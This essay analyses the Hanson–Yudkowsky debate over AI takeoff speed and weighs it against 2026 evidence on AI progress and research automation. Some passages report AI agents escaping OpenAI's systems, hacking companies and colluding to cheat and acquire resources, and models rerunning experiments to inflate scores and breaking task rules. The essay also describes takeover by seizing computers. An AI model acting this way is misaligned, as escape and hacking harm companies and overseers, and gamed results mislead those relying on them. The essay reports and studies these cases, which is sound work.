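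Hanson shared many of these tastes but asked why being hard to mimic should count as a reason in itself. Scripted service may be unpleasant, but it is cheaper and easier to manage, and customers may prefer to save money. He added that the industrial world is rich partly because people accept more structure at work than their ancestors would have tolerated. By Hanson's account, Christian had little response and seemed not to have considered the question before, though Hanson noted that comments on the site were evenly divided about who was right. Emulation would make the advice pointless anyway, because an em would copy a person's spontaneity along with everything else.

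Hanson wrote in the post that the episode appeared four weeks after his last one, and on 3 April he added a note about viewers' comments. The episode therefore probably went online on Saturday 2 April. If so, the 24 March date in his media list may be when it was recorded.

Hanson's conversation with Daniel Sarewitz that October was largely about human enhancement, and much less of it is on record. Hanson found they agreed more than he had expected. Listening again, he wished he had challenged the claim that regulation isn't what stops automation from displacing doctors. The point matters for his forecast of wages because people can keep work that the law reserves for them long after a machine can do it.

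On 29 October, the date he gives for that episode, Hanson also commented on a post at Econlib (2011) about the race between workers and machines. He expected a speedup with a big, sudden effect within a century but did not think it was close. Five years later, in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he still called emulation a good guess for the source of the next great transition, "sometime in the next century".

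### How far brain emulation has come

In 2008, Hanson expected computers and brain scans to be good enough for brain emulation within a few decades, but thought that models of every type of neuron part might take longer. His best examples in IEEE Spectrum were a model of a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and a Swedish simulation of 8 million neurons.

Scanning has improved much since then. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS Consortium, a large American collaboration, published a map of about a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. The sample contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was alive. A human brain has about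 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that sample.

Simulation has made progress too, though with much cruder models than Hanson had in mind. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from the fly's wiring. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding. The model applied the same simple electrical rule to every neuron, so the wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information. But the model could not learn, so it could not behave as the original fly would have over even a few hours. An em would need better models of the neurons as well as a far larger scan.

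## Where Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree

Yudkowsky expected programmers to build a thinking machine without copying a brain. He thought this might start a local takeoff, in which one AI outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought many firms and countries would share the gains, as they had with farming and industry. Both expected an enormous change and argued mainly about how many parties would take part in it.

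### The dialogues and the debate

Hanson began the exchange on Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008, and it ran into December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is their word for an AI's rapid rise through self-improvement.

Yudkowsky talked with Wilkinson on Bloggingheads in January 2009, just after the written debate. They discussed Barack Obama for the first 23 minutes, then rationality. A wiki entry on the debate, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, dates the live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital to June 2011.

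The dialogues contributed little to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky. The only early one was Hanson's talk with Wilkinson, and AI is not among its recorded subjects. In March 2011, three months before the live debate, Hanson's conversation with Smith brought his case for copying brains to a new audience. But he had already published a post called "Emulations Go Foom" in 2008, and his note on Overcoming Bias about the Smith conversation mentions neither Yudkowsky nor a local takeoff.

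### The case for an intelligence explosion

Before either man worked on the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky treats this as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much new ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

The rate of return matters because it determines whether an AI's improvement speeds up or slows down. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to double its ability, and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The next two doublings take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and any number of doublings would fit within 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Some physical limit would stop the process in practice, but perhaps only after the AI had far surpassed everyone else. If each doubling instead takes 25 percent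 longer than the last, because the AI makes the easy improvements first, it keeps improving but more and more slowly.

Human inventors have never fully closed the loop between what they invent and their ability to invent. A faster computer helps an engineer design the next one, but the engineer's brain stays the same. An AI could improve the part of itself that does the inventing. In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky called this "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs.

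He also thought a competitor's advantage could be hard to copy. Control of a computer can't be shared the way a good design can. An AI that took over poorly defended machines on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. Projects with different goals also have less reason than scientists to share discoveries.

Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain, and he thought farming was too small an innovation to compare with it. Humans displaced other species by thinking better, and no other species could buy or copy the improvement. If a few insights separate today's programs from a self-improving AI, the project that finds them could have the kind of advantage early humans had over other apes.

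### Hanson's objections

Hanson started by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s, Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that the team could have saved the project even by traveling through time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

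Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because his tools did little to improve the minds using them. That may explain why Engelbart failed, but it doesn't show that an AI could do without the thousands of small insights.

Hanson then listed factors that determine how far ahead the winner of a race finishes. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once helps a firm win again. It is smaller when rivals can copy one another, use common standards or depend on one another's products. He thought farming and industry had spread much more evenly than some earlier innovations because information leaked. After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including recursivity. They disagreed about how much each factor would matter.

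Hanson later described the objection in terms of "lumpiness", meaning how much progress comes in a few big steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he pointed out that a few famous papers get only a small share of all citations. The record speeds and efficiencies of locomotives since about 1800 also rose fairly smoothly. Big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which evens out the pace of progress.

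The lumpiness of AI progress also affects how much warning people get. If AI arrives in one jump, and the average wait is two centuries, there might be a half-percent chance of it each year, which Hanson accepted was enough to justify preparing immediately. If it takes thousands of steps, the date varies less and people can see it coming. The citation figures are only indirect evidence about lumpiness, because they measure how much attention papers receive, not how much each discovery adds to a machine's ability.

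In Richard Hanania's 2023 interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1 percent. He argued that any ordinary corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than one person and can improve itself, yet no firm takes over the world. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary firm can't copy its best engineer a million times or make her think faster, while an AI company can do something close to both.

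Hanson's economic point is stronger. Investors already look for the cheapest ways to improve anything, so a sudden local explosion requires a much easier way that everyone else has missed. But Hanson believed such an opportunity would eventually arise for brain emulations, which leaves open whether one project could keep it to itself.

### Why "gradualist" is misleading

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's 2008 position as a gradual revolution, in which inventions build on one another over decades or centuries. That is a fair description of the buildup, but Hanson expects much faster growth afterward. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition lasting about a decade, probably within the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double "every few months or faster". His older estimates put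 the doubling time in weeks.

A world like that would give governments and workers very little time to adjust, even if ten thousand firms were growing at the same time. According to Hanania, Hanson expects artificial life to rule the planet eventually and doubts that it will be much like us. Hanson is a "gradualist" only in the sense that he expects many small steps, shared among many parties.

### One winner or many

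The leading AI companies were still close in ability in late 2026. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of ability and trailed it by three points on another. Google had also just released new models. This is much closer to the race Hanson described than to a single project pulling ahead from obscurity.

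Public rankings leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. The research nonprofit METR examined one company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Evidently, Anthropic believes its rivals would use whatever leaked. It also has some ability to prevent leaks, which a local takeoff would require.

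A small lead could also become a large one if progress sped up. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only 19 percent better. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as good, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as good. Hanson could still be right if copying also sped up, so that the lead shrank from three months to a few days. Nobody knows whether it would, so the present race supports Hanson's view without ruling out what Yudkowsky fears.

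Yudkowsky has continued to press his case, publishing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in September 2025. A year later, the post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems onto the internet and later hacked other companies. Groups of agents had cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This resembles the seizure of computers that Yudkowsky described in 2008, but none of these groups grew into anything like a takeover.

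Hanson discussed large language models at the MindFest conference in 2025. Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models* describes the interview as covering decision making, prediction markets, astrobiology and AI consciousness, but does not mention takeoff.

### General insight or accumulated knowledge

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. On this view, progress should come from people adding one specialized ability after another. He had long admired Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, and titled a 2008 post "I Heart Cyc".

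Developers build a language model by training one large network to predict text, then training it further by rewarding good answers. The same network can then write software, prove theorems and give legal advice, though nobody built a separate tool for each. This and the failure of hand-built databases to produce anything comparable both count against Hanson.

Today's language models learned from a vast amount of text written by millions of people over centuries. Hanson was right that a capable mind needs a great deal of knowledge, even if he was wrong about how it would acquire it. The history doesn't fit Yudkowsky's view that a few insights would be decisive very well either. The best candidate for such an insight is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind these models, but getting from there to current systems took years of larger training runs and many smaller improvements. Yudkowsky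 later wrote that AI in the 2010s had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson that it would.

Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speedup on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those two fields, so developers can reward a model for correct ones. If ability were one general quantity, an improvement in mathematics should carry over to everything else. Some of it apparently does, but less than Yudkowsky's argument requires.

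Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind, especially evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their design. He thought several modest changes had made culture and language possible. Language models show that a single training method can produce a much wider range of skills than he expected, though they can't settle the question about brains.

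### Copied brains or trained networks

Yudkowsky was right about which kind of AI would come first. Nobody has built a brain emulation, but companies sell trained networks that do long stretches of skilled work. When Hanson described three ways to build a mind to Smith in 2011, he preferred another approach to the learning algorithm.

Hanson's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive also looks wrong. In 2019, he thought it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He argued that almost all experienced researchers said it wasn't close, and that the excitement over AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was like the excitement of earlier booms. His point about AlphaGo was sensible, since skill at one game is weak evidence of skill at other tasks. The systems of 2026 are much harder to dismiss this way because they perform well on so many tasks.

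Yudkowsky was only partly right here, because "designed" describes these systems poorly. Developers choose the network's structure and its training, but nobody writes the rules it ends up using, so an AI trying to improve itself could not simply correct mistakes in its source code. It might have to run expensive training experiments, as human researchers do.

### Past growth or the mechanics of self-improvement

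Hanson argues from history. He counted no more than three times when tools improving one another had permanently changed the world's growth rate, and none of them began with a single small team taking over. Yudkowsky reasons about what happens when an AI improves itself. Nothing like that has ever existed, so history is a weak guide to it, but Yudkowsky's approach is also weak if nobody can measure the returns to self-improvement. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI concluded that the debate over an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data than most people realize, and recommended experiments.

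Economic growth still looks like that of the industrial era. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. At that rate it would double in about 16 years. This figure covers only one quarter in one country, but an economy that doubled in weeks or months would be obvious even from that. It isn't evidence against a later jump, because Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected ordinary growth until then.

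Measures of AI ability are rising much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest estimates of models' "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, mostly software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at the same pace would multiply this by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

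In Yudkowsky's scenario the doubling time shrinks, so a steady doubling time is not yet an explosion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months, so the pace has changed little by this measure. The same article reports a result that favors Hanson. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

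The evidence from inside Anthropic is better for Yudkowsky. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an estimate from METR's report that abilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI itself and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the published version of the report omits the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

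A twofold speedup could also be close to the limit for some kinds of automation. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that AI could already do the coding, a major part of AI research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long, a speedup of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace if people still had to choose the questions and interpret the results, so an explosion requires AI to do those parts as well.

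So far, AI has done badly at inventing new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent one. They compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, unknown to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded results that broke the rules. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

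Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, knowing that this would inflate their results. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still didn't match it, which suggests they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just finding them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

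These failures support Hanson's view that research takes many different abilities and that excelling at some of them is not enough. The failures may not last, since Owen and Bye also reported that recent models do far better on the task than models would have a year earlier. The Anthropic findings come from systems that outsiders can't test. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is among those who remain skeptical that self-improvement will lead to a sudden takeoff.

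In a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, two forecasters estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Hanson's 2023 estimate of less than 1 percent was for a narrower event, a fast takeoff that ends the world, so neither estimate directly contradicts it.
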